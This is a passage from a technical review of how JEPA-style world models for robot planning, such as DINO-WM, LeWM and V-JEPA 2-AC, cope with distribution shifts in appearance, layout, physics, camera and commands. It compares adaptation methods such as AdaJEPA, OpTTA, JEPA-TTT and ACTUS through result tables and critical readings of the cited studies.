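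On a real arm, each planner attempted six tasks 20 times. Flat planning succeeded in 24 of the 120 trials, HWM in 30, H-JEPA in 36 and RS-JEPA in 64. On the blocked-drawer task, RS-JEPA succeeded 12 times and HWM four times. Before practising on the robot, RS-JEPA had succeeded in only 26 of 120 trials. The practice took 360 episodes on the robot and about 10,000 for each simulated set of tasks, so the approach loses some of the appeal of planning from existing recordings alone.

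## Performance outside the training distribution

Planning with a world model trained on recorded data works only to the extent that the data cover the situations encountered at test time. A pretrained encoder might reduce this dependence. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that DINOv2's features make a world model robust enough to need less data for each task, but they also say that DINO-WM requires data with good coverage of states and actions.

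### Two training distributions

A world model with a frozen encoder depends on two datasets of very different size. Meta trained DINOv2, the encoder in DINO-WM, on 142 million images. DINO-WM's predictor for the Wall task learned from 1,920 random walks of 50 steps each, all in the same two rooms. Only the random walks include actions, so the model can learn what actions do only from them.

A scene can therefore resemble the encoder's training data but not the predictor's. A photograph of a kitchen in another city resembles many of the images DINOv2 was trained on, but the training data for a predictor trained in one laboratory doesn't show how that kitchen's drawers move. The reverse can also happen. Few photographs look like Push-T, which has flat coloured shapes on a plain background, but the predictor is trained on thousands of recordings of it.

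Shifts also differ in what they change, and each kind causes a different difficulty.

| What changes | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and behaviour | Push-T goals taken from random movements | The predictor meets states that its recordings rarely contain |
| Appearance | A recoloured block or background | Features change although the motion does not |
| Layout | A door in a new place | The predictor has to apply what it knows about walls elsewhere |
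| Objects | A block of a new shape | The same push turns the block differently |
| Physics | A more slippery table | A single image may not show the difference |
| Camera | The robot seen from another side | The same command moves the arm in a different direction in the image |
| Robot | A simulated arm in place of a real one | Commands can differ in size, timing and effect |

The planner can also cause a distribution shift when the environment has not changed. Terver and colleagues compared two predictors on Wall, one that receives actions as separate vectors and one that appends them to the patches. Their prediction losses were identical on training and validation data. During planning, however, the predictor with separate action vectors sometimes led the planner to choose extremely large actions, and it succeeded less often.

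### Why good features do not guarantee good plans

The argument that frozen features should help a world model generalise needs three claims to hold in the new scene:

1. The encoder represents the scene well.
2. The predictor is accurate on the features of that scene.
3. Plans with a lower planning cost really do end closer to the goal.

If all three hold and the search finds a low-cost plan, the plan should work. But pretraining on web images directly supports only the claim about the encoder.

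A predictor can fail even when its visual features are good, for example when friction varies. A block can slide twice as far on one table as on another that looks identical. DINOv2 would rightly give both tables the same features, so a predictor that sees one still image would have to be wrong about at least one of them. Several frames of motion could reveal the difference, but only a predictor trained on varied friction would have learned to use that information.

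Detailed features can make prediction harder. A general-purpose encoder should record whether a block is red or blue, because colour matters for many tasks. But a predictor trained only on red blocks has had no training on features like those of a blue block. It would do better with features that do not depend on colour, which an encoder can lack even if it represents scenes very well.

The planning cost can be less accurate, because an error that is the same for every plan doesn't change the planner's choice. A difference in colour between the table and the one in the goal picture does harm only if it affects the cost of some plans more than others. That could happen if the predictor is less accurate with the new colour under some actions than under others.

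### More recordings with the same encoder

DINO-WM fails at Push-T when trained on few recordings, despite its pretrained encoder, as the earlier data-size experiment showed. Zhou and colleagues also decoded each model's predictions into images and compared them with the real frames using LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in a neural network's features.

| Recordings | Success (%) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
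|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 0.006 |
| 18,500 | 92 | 0.005 |

As the number of recordings increased from 5,000 to 18,500, the success rate rose by 20 percentage points, even though image quality, measured by LPIPS, barely improved (LPIPS fell by only 0.002).

Some of the benefit of more recordings may come from longer training. Zhou and colleagues trained their models for 100 passes through the data. If they did the same here, the model with 200 recordings received about one ninetieth as many weight updates as the model with 18,500. Terver and colleagues fixed the number of updates and trained on 2%, 10%, 50% or 100% of each dataset. Planning still improved with more data on every dataset when the test resembled the training recordings.

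More DROID data clearly improved planning on Terver and colleagues' own videos of a real arm, but did not clearly do so in Robocasa, which they attribute to the gap between the two settings. So more recordings reliably help in situations similar to the recorded ones, but may do little in others.

### Unseen walls, shapes and particle counts

Zhou and colleagues tested changes in layout and objects with WallRandom, PushObj and GranularRandom. The table compares each result with the model's score on the corresponding standard task. The models in the bottom four rows use DINO-WM's predictor design with different features.

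| Model | Wall → unseen wall positions (success) | Push-T → unseen block shapes (success) | Granular → fewer particles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.37 → 0.86 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 0.30 → 0.18 | 1.05 → 1.53 |
| R3M features | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.95 → 1.12 |
| ResNet-18 features | 0.12 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| DINOv2 single vector | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.79 → 1.36 |
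| DINO-WM (DINOv2 patches) | 0.96 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.34 | 0.26 → 0.63 |

DINO-WM has the best score on all three tests, but the drops are hard to interpret because the training data often changed as well.

On Wall, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 96% with the fixed wall to 82% with unseen walls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the general concept of walls and doors. However, the WallRandom model trained on 10,240 recordings with many wall positions, over five times as many as the fixed-wall model. Three of the other feature sets scored higher on unseen walls than on the fixed wall, with ResNet-18 rising from 12% to 40%. Unfamiliar walls are unlikely to make the task easier, so the larger and more varied dataset probably helped. It may also have made DINO-WM's drop smaller.

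Handling unseen walls does not seem to require web-scale pretraining either. DreamerV3 learned its representation from the recordings alone and succeeded in 76% of trials with unseen walls. If Zhou and colleagues used 50 trials per model, as in their main tests, DINO-WM succeeded in only three more trials than DreamerV3.

PLDM's results support the same conclusion, since it too learns its encoder from the task's recordings. Vlad Sobal and colleagues trained it on recordings from as few as five maze layouts and tested it on new ones. It generalised better than the goal-conditioned reinforcement-learning methods in their comparison, which train a policy to reach whatever goal the user gives. Terver and colleagues note that its advantage was greatest when the training recordings showed poor behaviour. Planning itself may explain much of this advantage, because a world model that has learned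 that walls stop the ball can be used to plan a route through a new maze, whereas a policy has learned which way to turn in the mazes it was trained on.

New block shapes were much harder. DINO-WM succeeded in 34% of PushObj trials, compared with 90% on Push-T. Zhou and colleagues explain that four training shapes are too few for the model to infer the relevant physical properties. This makes sense, because a push that slides a square straight ahead can spin an L-shaped block, and the predictor must infer that difference from the outline.

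The two tasks also differ in their training data and goals. The Push-T recordings are noisy replays of expert demonstrations, while the 20,000 PushObj recordings show random movements, which probably include less useful contact with the block. The Push-T goals were feasible within 25 steps, while the PushObj goals were random. A score on the four training shapes, with the same kind of data and goals, would show how much of the 56-point difference comes from the new shapes.

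The particle test gives the clearest comparison of the three because it reuses the models from the standard Granular task. With fewer than half as many particles, DINO-WM's Chamfer distance rose from 0.26 to 0.63. Some of this rise may come from the measure itself, because halving the number of particles in a square of the same size widens the typical gap between neighbours by about 40%. That can increase the Chamfer distance even if the robot gathers the particles equally well.

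Zhou and colleagues suggest that patch features help here because each patch still looks like patches from training, even if the whole image does not. DINO-WM's lead over the single-vector version is consistent with this, but DINO-WM's score still became 2.4 times worse. Familiar patches are not enough for accurate prediction, because the predictor also combines information across patches, and a small pile moves differently from a large one.

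### Goals from random movements

DINO-WM can fail most Push-T trials even when the scene is unchanged. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of DINO-WM and varied only the source of the test starts and goals. It succeeded in 94% of trials when these came from expert demonstrations and in 12% when they came from recordings of random movements.

The colours, shapes and physics were the same in both tests, so it is unlikely that the encoder's failing to recognise the scene was the cause. The test states came from different behaviour. An expert pushes the block with a purpose, while random movement probably puts the pusher in positions and at speeds that are rare in the training recordings.

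Goals from random movements might simply be harder to reach, and comparing the results with those of other models helps to check this. In the later version of the study, Maes and colleagues tested three models trained on the same expert recordings.

| Model | Expert goals (% success) | Goals from random movements (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94 | 50.8 |
| PLDM | 78 | 50.8 |
| DINO-WM | 92 | 20.0 |

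All three models did worse on the random-movement goals, so these goals are harder for models trained on expert data. They were still reachable, because each lay 25 steps after its start in a recording and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. LeWM reached half of them. The difficulty of the goals cannot explain why DINO-WM, which almost tied with LeWM on expert goals, fell so much further.

The pusher's small size may be the reason. Random movement often misses the block, so reaching a goal generated this way may mostly require putting the pusher in the right place. The pusher covers only a few patches, so it has little influence on DINO-WM's planning cost. In the earlier probe tests, a linear probe also recovered the pusher's position much less precisely from DINOv2 features than from LeWM's. Giving the pusher's patches more weight in the cost would be a simple test of this explanation.

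The difference between DINO-WM's 12% in the earlier version and 20% in the later one could easily be chance, because with 50 trials each it would be four trials.

### Changes of colour, size and shape

Maes and colleagues also changed one property of the Push-T scene at a time. The "anchor" in the table is a green T drawn on the surface. It was the target in the original Push-T, but Zhou and colleagues made it a fixed landmark unrelated to the goal.

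| Change | LeWM (% success) | PLDM (% success) | DINO-WM (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Anchor size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Anchor angle | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Pusher angle | 14 | 22 | 12 |
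| Anchor position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Pusher velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

In DINO-WM's column, the 13 scores for changed scenes range from 4% to 20%, but the model succeeds in only 12% to 20% of trials in unchanged scenes when the goals come from random movements. The later version specifies that the changed scenes used goals of this kind. The earlier version lists the same 13 scores but gives 94% as the unchanged score, which makes a new colour appear to cause a severe drop. That 94% was measured on expert goals.

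DINO-WM averages 12.9% over the 13 changes, but comparison with the right baseline shows that nearly all of the fall from 94% comes from the choice of goals. The scores for single changes are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials each, so most of the differences between DINO-WM's scores could be due to chance.

The two scores of 4%, one for a resized pusher and the other for a moved anchor, probably reflect real losses in performance. DINOv2 should represent a green T just as well in a new position, and the anchor's position is irrelevant to the task. The failure is more likely in the predictor, which was trained with the anchor in only one place. A position probe trained on ordinary scenes and applied to the changed ones could test this by showing whether the features still contain the correct positions.

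LeWM and PLDM lose much more from the changes than DINO-WM, each falling from 50.8% to an average of 18.6%. The contrast is clearest across the four colour changes, where LeWM averages 13.5%, PLDM 10.5% and DINO-WM 16.5%, although DINO-WM started from a much lower baseline. One would expect this if an encoder trained on millions of varied images copes better with new colours than one trained only on Push-T.

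The low baseline weakens that conclusion. The few random-movement goals that DINO-WM can reach may be so easy that it can reach them in any colour. Recolouring scenes with expert goals, where DINO-WM starts above 90%, would be a much better test. DINO-WM's advantage also doesn't extend to other changes, such as in object size, where LeWM averaged 22.7% and DINO-WM 11.3%.

Maes and colleagues examined the effect of background colour on LeWM more closely. Success stayed high for backgrounds near the usual white and for shades of green, the colour of the anchor, but collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. They think LeWM relies on particular contrasts between the objects and the background instead of the geometry of the task. They also covered parts of the image with coloured squares. A few squares did little harm to the models' performance, but success fell quickly as the number grew.

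None of the 13 changes alters friction, mass or gravity, so these results leave open how well the models cope with new physics.

### From real recordings to a simulated kitchen

Transfer from DROID to Robocasa changes the scene, the objects, the rendering and the physics at once. Terver and colleagues matched the gripper and the actions to DROID. They also built shorter tasks, because Robocasa's own pick-and-place tasks were too long for their planner, but success was still low.

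| Model | Reach an object (% success) | Place an object (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 19.1 | 21.7 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | 16.2 | 33.1 |
| Terver and colleagues' improved model | 25.4 | 30.7 |

The improved model's performance on the Reach task varied widely between training runs. Terver and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds. At the end of training, its DROID score averaged 46.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the three runs performed almost identically on data like their own. On Reach, the average was 22.9% with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. With 32 Reach episodes per run, chance would account for a standard deviation of only about seven points. Models that perform alike on familiar data can therefore perform very differently in a new setting, and a good DROID score is a poor guide to which of them will transfer.

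The model also made a systematic error in the Reach episodes, always predicting a scene shifted to the left of the real one. This shift was less clear in the real-arm videos. The models rarely managed to pick up objects, which Terver and colleagues attribute to slight errors in the gripper's estimated position. Such errors matter most for small objects.

Both settings use a Franka arm, so this experiment doesn't measure transfer to a different kind of robot.

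### Sensitivity to the camera position

Although the models had trained on images from both the left and right DROID cameras, they could not handle an arbitrary view. In Robocasa, they needed a virtual camera near the DROID viewpoint.

The camera's position matters because the robot's commands specify directions, such as moving the gripper five centimetres along the x-axis. The model receives no information about where the camera is, so it has to infer from the image which way the x-axis points. Seeing the robot's base would help, but it is often out of view.

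Assran and colleagues measured the resulting error in V-JEPA 2-AC. They placed the camera at several angles around the table and recorded random horizontal movements of the arm. For each pair of successive frames, they used the model to infer the action that best explained the change, then compared it with the real action. The two differed mainly by a rotation, whose size changed almost linearly with the camera's angle, so the model had not learned to compensate for the viewpoint. The team therefore tried several camera positions by hand before its trials in new laboratories, and the success rates from those trials apply to a well-chosen camera position.

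Frequent replanning makes a rotation error less harmful. If the model misjudges the direction of every movement by 30 degrees, a five-centimetre step ends 2.6 centimetres from where the planner intended. The step still brings the gripper about four centimetres closer to a goal 20 centimetres away, and the next plan starts from a new image. Without new images, three such steps in a straight line would end 7.8 centimetres from the intended point. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every action, so it can reach a goal along a curved path even with a fairly large rotation error.

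Replanning would not correct a constant sideways shift like the one in Robocasa. If the model always predicts the gripper three centimetres too far left, the planner compensates by aiming three centimetres too far right. Every new plan repeats the error, so the gripper settles beside the object, which may be close enough to count as reaching it but not to pick it up.

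## Methods for coping with distribution shift

Errors that replanning cannot correct require a change to the latent state, the predictor or the commands sent to the robot. Researchers published methods of all three kinds in 2026, but mostly tested them on different shifts, so the success rates are rarely comparable.

### Filtering the background out of the latent state

A general-purpose encoder keeps details of the background. In DINOv2, the background tends to dominate the first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) reports this for PointMaze images with DINOv2 and two other encoders.

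The frozen features are also the predictor's targets, so the predictor has to reproduce the floor as well as the ball. A new floor changes most of the 196 patches.

JEPA-Bisim keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a small encoder on top of it that reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 32. The predictor and the planner use only the reduced features. The encoder is meant to place two states close together if actions have the same consequences in both, an idea known as bisimulation.

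Suppose two images show a ball at position 2, one on a chequered floor and the other on a plain floor. A push to the right moves the ball to position 3 in both, and every later push also has the same effect in both. The bisimulation distance between the two states is zero, even though their DINOv2 features differ in most patches. If one image had a wall just to the right of the ball, the same push would leave the ball at position 2 in that image, and the distance would be positive.

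The formal definition is

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W(next states from z, next states from z′)

where r is the reward, γ is a number below 1, and W measures how far apart two sets of possible outcomes are. If each state has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two next states. Toso and colleagues drop the reward term because JEPA world models train without rewards. They train the small encoder so that its latent states w satisfy, as nearly as possible,

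‖w − w′‖ = γ‖P(w, a) − P(w′, a′)‖

The actions a and a′ come from separate recordings and can differ. The rule therefore compares how the states tend to develop under the recorded behaviour, which is a looser test than applying the same action to both states.

Without rewards, only an encoder that gives every image the same latent state satisfies this rule exactly. The rule requires the largest distance between any two latent states, D, to equal γ times another distance, which is at most D. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero. To prevent this collapse, the training penalises features that vary too little. The penalty exempts the first principal component, which leaves the encoder free to discard the background.

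The main alternative in the experiments is domain randomisation, which trains a model on deliberately varied appearances. Toso and colleagues gave 40% of DINO-WM's PointMaze recordings random background colours or gradients. The table shows percentage success rates over 50 trials, calculated from the relative losses in the paper. The Push-T models trained on only 1,000 samples.

| Change at test time | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, DINO-WM with randomisation | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
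|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 78 | 48 | 36 |
| Slight colour change | 72 | 82 | 80 | 38 | 36 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 | 38 | 36 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 | 14 | 32 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 | 24 | 32 |
| Moving coloured dots | 78 | 82 | 82 | 12 | 30 |

On PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim is about as successful on new backgrounds as on the normal one. Background randomisation protects equally well against mild changes but less well against large ones. The large gradient lay outside the range of backgrounds used for randomisation, so a wider range might have closed the gap. On Push-T, JEPA-Bisim does worse than DINO-WM in the normal scene but better after large changes. The test used so few training samples that it doesn't show whether a fully trained DINO-WM would be as fragile.

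The source of the robustness is also uncertain. JEPA-Bisim was trained only on the normal background, so no pair of training images showed the same state on two different backgrounds. The compression to 32 numbers and the exemption for the first principal component may explain much of the result. Training the same small encoder without the bisimulation loss would show how much that loss contributes.

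Bisimulation addresses only changes that do not affect the dynamics, so it does not help with a slippery table or a new block shape. It could also remove information the user cares about. A red cup and a blue cup of the same shape respond identically to every push, so bisimulation training does little to make an encoder preserve their colours, even if the goal image shows the red one on the shelf.

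*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TC-WM, which selects features by their relation to the robot's body. TC-WM projects the DINOv2 features and proprioception into a compact latent state. One training loss ties part of this state to the robot's joint and gripper readings, and another trains the model to predict the next readings. A third requires a decoder to recover the original features from the compact state, which prevents collapse. This third loss works against the selection, because recovering the features means keeping some of the background.

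TC-WM planned more successfully than DINO-WM on three robot-arm tasks (Lift, Can and Square) with a planner that generates future latent states by diffusion. On the simpler tasks with CEM, it only matched the strongest alternative. The evidence on distribution shift is limited. Fu and colleagues added noise to the input images and compared pictures decoded from the predictions. On Lift, a standard measure of image similarity fell by 2.5% for TC-WM and 4.8% for DINO-WM. They did not report planning success under these changes, and decoded pictures are a poor guide to it. TC-WM also needs proprioception during training, and its compression loses visual detail on tasks such as Push-T.

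### Updating the predictor during the task

Every action an agent executes provides a new training example, because the camera shows what the predictor should have predicted. AdaJEPA, by Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, uses these examples while the agent works:

1. Plan with the current model and execute the first block of actions.
2. Encode the new image and store the transition, keeping only the five most recent ones.
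3. Take one gradient step that reduces the squared prediction error on the stored transitions.
4. Plan again with the updated model.

The update changes only a few layers. By default, these are the last layers of the predictor and, unless the encoder is frozen, the last layers of the encoder. Each episode starts from the original weights.

Most of the tests used a small encoder trained from scratch. On block shapes absent from training, AdaJEPA nearly doubled the success rate. In unseen mazes, success with CEM rose from 49.3% to 55.3%, and to 70.7% when the update changed the first layer of the predictor instead of the last. Changes in mass and damping hardly hurt the frozen model, so the update had little to correct. This is perhaps because the model can infer the new dynamics from its three frames of history. Gains were also small when Wang and colleagues coloured the block or the fixed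 landmark red. They suspect that the model uses colour to tell the two apart.

The AdaJEPA paper tested its update with DINO-WM only on the normal Push-T scene, where success rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference within the noise. The update added 0.03 seconds to a 9.5-second search. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) provides a more useful test, applying seven image corruptions to Push-T, including blur, darkening and a sideways shift of the image. AdaJEPA's update raised DINO-WM's average success from 45.3% to 57.1% with the encoder still frozen.

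One would expect such gains to come from learning how actions work in the new scene. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, found a simpler cause. On PushObj they reproduced a gain of 25.4 percentage points, but one-step error on recordings that the update had not used changed by only −2% to +4%. The useful part of the update was a shift δ that moved the predicted outcomes of all candidate plans by the same amount. Under the usual planning cost,

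‖(ẑ + δ) − z*‖² = ‖ẑ − (z* − δ)‖²

so shifting every prediction is equivalent to moving the goal. If the model always predicts the gripper three centimetres too far left, a shift of three centimetres to the right repairs the predictions. Asking the unrepaired model to aim three centimetres to the left of the goal has the same effect.

Adding only this shared shift to the frozen model recovered 94% of the gain on PushObj, and removing it from the updated model left no detectable gain. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment with DINO-WM on Push-T. The table gives success rates in per cent for the five corruptions under which the update helped.

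| Corruption | Frozen model | AdaJEPA's update | Frozen model plus shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 47.3 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| Changed gamma (brightness curve) | 53.3 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Image moved by 5 pixels | 42.7 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Doubled contrast | 16.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Strong darkening | 16.7 | 29.3 | 38.7 |

The shift alone did at least as well as the full update every time. AdaJEPA can therefore correct the kind of constant error that replanning does not remove, but these results give little evidence that it learns which actions have different effects. The shift has to suit the current state, since shifts from other episodes with the same block shape recovered only about a third of the gain.

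More than half of the PushObj gain disappeared when Zou and colleagues judged success only by the block's position. Much of the benefit therefore came from placing the pusher more accurately. They also tried adding the average of recent prediction errors to each new prediction, which requires no training. This recovered 78% of the gain on PushObj but had no detectable benefit for LeWM.

### When the agent's own data mislead it

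An agent that learns from its own actions sees only the outcomes of actions it chose. If its model wrongly predicts that a door is blocked, the planner never tries the door, so no update corrects the mistake, even if predictions improve elsewhere in the room.

OpTTA, the method that Mete and colleagues propose, adds the planning cost to the update:

loss = prediction error + α × average planning cost of the candidate plans

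The gradient step changes the model's weights, not the actions, so the model's predictions about reaching the goal become more optimistic. If they are wrong, the plan fails when the agent tries it, and the resulting transition corrects the model. This remedy is risky because planners already exploit overly favourable predictions, and it assumes that the agent can tolerate failed attempts.

Across eight shifted settings, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA. For DINO-WM the difference was small (58.8% against 57.1%), and the time per replanning step rose from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds. In TwoRoom with corrupted images, both methods lowered LeWM's success rate, from 61.0% to 57.6% with AdaJEPA and to 57.2% with OpTTA. Mete and colleagues do not identify the reason.

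Updating on five transitions can also worsen the model's predictions on other data. When Zou and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate, one-step error on unused recordings rose by 29% to 106%, although planning success still improved. Restoring the original weights after each episode limits the damage but discards what the model learned during that episode.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, instead keep the weight updates from one episode to the next. They trained LeWM's predictor through 500 episodes of one fixed change in dynamics, sampling from all the transitions collected so far. They froze the encoder and replaced the goal image with a network trained beforehand to estimate the reward. Over eight such changes, prediction error fell by 83% on average, and the best task score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison with the same number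 of updates, the score reached 0.729 when the weights were kept between episodes and 0.289 when they were reset.

Unlike AdaJEPA's small corrections, these updates evidently taught the model new dynamics, but they required hundreds of practice episodes and carry a risk of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when the original dynamics return, or when the appearance changes at the same time.

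### Correcting the commands around a frozen model

*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) leaves all the weights unchanged and tests whether the robot is carrying out its commands as given. It covers faults that transform every command in the same way, such as a misaligned axis or a slipped joint. If the planner sends the movement u, the robot executes Tu, where the matrix T can rotate, stretch, shrink or skew the movement.

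The size of the prediction error is a poor alarm for such faults. A weak motor makes the robot move less, and small movements are easier to predict, so the error can fall although the robot is faulty. ACTUS looks at the direction of the error instead:

1. Record the model's usual errors on runs without a fault.
2. After each block of actions, subtract the predicted latent state from the observed one.
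3. For each type of distortion, calculate how a small amount of it would change the prediction, and measure how much of the error points that way.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set on the normal runs.
5. Find the T under which the frozen model best explains the observations, and from then on send T⁻¹u instead of u.

Suppose a fault rotates every movement anticlockwise by 30 degrees, and the planned movement is one unit to the right, (1, 0). ACTUS sends (0.87, −0.5), which the fault turns into (1, 0).

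Li and colleagues tested DINO-WM with randomly drawn faults, including rotations of up to 45 degrees and movements scaled by 0.5 to 1.25. Correcting for the estimated fault raised success on Push-T from 54.0% to 72.0%, compared with 78.0% without a fault. A planner given the true fault at the first opportunity to correct it reached 73.0%, so the estimates were accurate. On OGBench Cube, correction raised success from 35.9% to 42.9%, compared with 50.0% without a fault. All 113 faults in the DINO-WM tests raised an alarm, and there were no false alarms in held-out runs without a fault.

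These alarms were fast partly because ACTUS pooled data from 50 episodes with the same fault. A single robot has to collect evidence one episode at a time. In a test on Cube with LeWM, one robot obtained, within sixteen episodes, 86% of the gain available from knowing the true fault.

The same study compared ACTUS with methods that update the model, using LeWM on Push-T.

| Method | Success with faults (%) |
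|---|---|
| Frozen model | 65.0 |
| AdaJEPA | 62.7 |
| OpTTA | 60.0 |
| JEPA-TTT | 67.3 |
| ACTUS | 86.2 |

The test favours ACTUS, because its matrix can represent every fault tested. The test still illustrates the danger of adapting to misleading data. Li and colleagues suggest that the updates changed the predictor to compensate for a fault in the commands, and that there were too few transitions to do this well.

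In a test on a real SO-101 arm, the base joint was turned by 10 degrees without the joint sensors registering it. ACTUS estimated the rotation at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about as small as the arm's normal variation between repeats. The test used LeWM models trained on that arm.

V-JEPA 2-AC makes rotation errors of a similar form when its camera is at an unfamiliar angle, so ACTUS might reduce them too. But moving the camera also changes the features, and the experiments changed only the commands.

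Many shifts lie outside what a matrix applied to the command can express. New backgrounds, block shapes and wall layouts are obvious examples. Others affect movement but still don't fit:

- A constant drift moves the robot even when the command is zero, and no matrix turns zero into a movement.
- A delay makes the result depend on earlier commands.
- A fault that changes with the robot's position needs a different matrix in each place.
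- The way ACTUS constructs T also rules out a mirror-reversed axis.

JEPA-TTT is more general in this respect, since its tests included delays and faults that depended on position.

### What an alarm leaves undecided

ACTUS can detect some disturbances outside its family of distortions, because they cause prediction errors that none of those distortions explain. The alarm shows only that the model no longer fits the world. The cause could be a heavier block, a sticky wheel or a shadow, and each would need a different response. A robot could stop or ask for help, which may prevent damage but does not complete the task.

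Even a perfect diagnosis of a fault may not fully restore performance. If a fault halves every movement, a planned movement of 0.8 requires a command of 1.6, but the simulators accept nothing above 1. On Cube with LeWM, a planner that knew the true fault from the start succeeded in 46.7% of trials, compared with 52.0% without a fault. Waiting for the alarm lowers success further, because the robot acts on the uncorrected plan in the meantime.

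An alarm does not always mean the task is in danger. In TwoRoom, the frozen planner succeeded in 75.2% of trials with faults and 76.0% without them, presumably because replanning was enough to reach the goal despite the faults.

Detection is still useful for deciding when not to correct the commands. When Li and colleagues let ACTUS make corrections without waiting for an alarm, success on Cube fell by 7.5 points when there was no fault, because the method treated the model's errors as a fault. These errors also vary from one session to the next, and Li and colleagues prove that a fault smaller than this variation can't be detected within a session, however many episodes the robot runs, unless it has fault-free data from the same session for comparison.

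ACTUS also differs from the round-trip check on adversarial plans, which compares a plan with its own predicted states before execution. That check cannot detect a new fault in the robot, because the plan may match the frozen model's predictions perfectly even when the fault has made those predictions wrong.

### Adaptation or broader data

Collecting more varied interaction data is the obvious alternative to these methods. Wang and colleagues compared it with AdaJEPA's update on PushObj. A frozen model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded in 28.1% of trials with familiar shapes. Adding the update raised this to 60.8%, while training on 16 times as many recordings without the update raised it to only 43.5%.

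That comparison probably overstates the benefit of adaptation, because some of the gain made up for incomplete training. Zou and colleagues note that the released PushObj model, which was trained on four shapes, had completed only three of its five planned passes through the data. When they trained it further, the frozen model's success rate rose from about 34% to 43.3%, and the gain from adaptation shrank from 25.4 to 15.5 points.

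Varied training data also helps a model that adapts. AdaJEPA succeeded in 51.9% of trials with unseen shapes when trained on 16,000 recordings covering four shapes, and in 45.8% when trained on the same number of recordings of a single shape. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating the model can compensate for limited data, but not fully for features that the training never required.

Which kind of data to collect depends on the shift. For changes in appearance, domain randomisation needs no new robot time if a simulator or image editor can vary the recordings, and with it DINO-WM handled changes within the randomised range well. Changes in physics require data from real interaction. JEPA-TTT also collects such data, but only 500 episodes. On six of the eight changes, its adapted model performed nearly as well as, or slightly better than, one trained on 3,000 episodes of the new dynamics.

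With broader training data, the mistakes happen before deployment, whereas a model that adapts has to make some of them during deployment. But nobody can record every fault in advance. If a joint is rotated, estimating a few numbers from a few episodes takes far less work than recording the robot at every possible angle. Recording many shapes is still the better option for handling a block of a new shape, because a few numbers can't describe that change.
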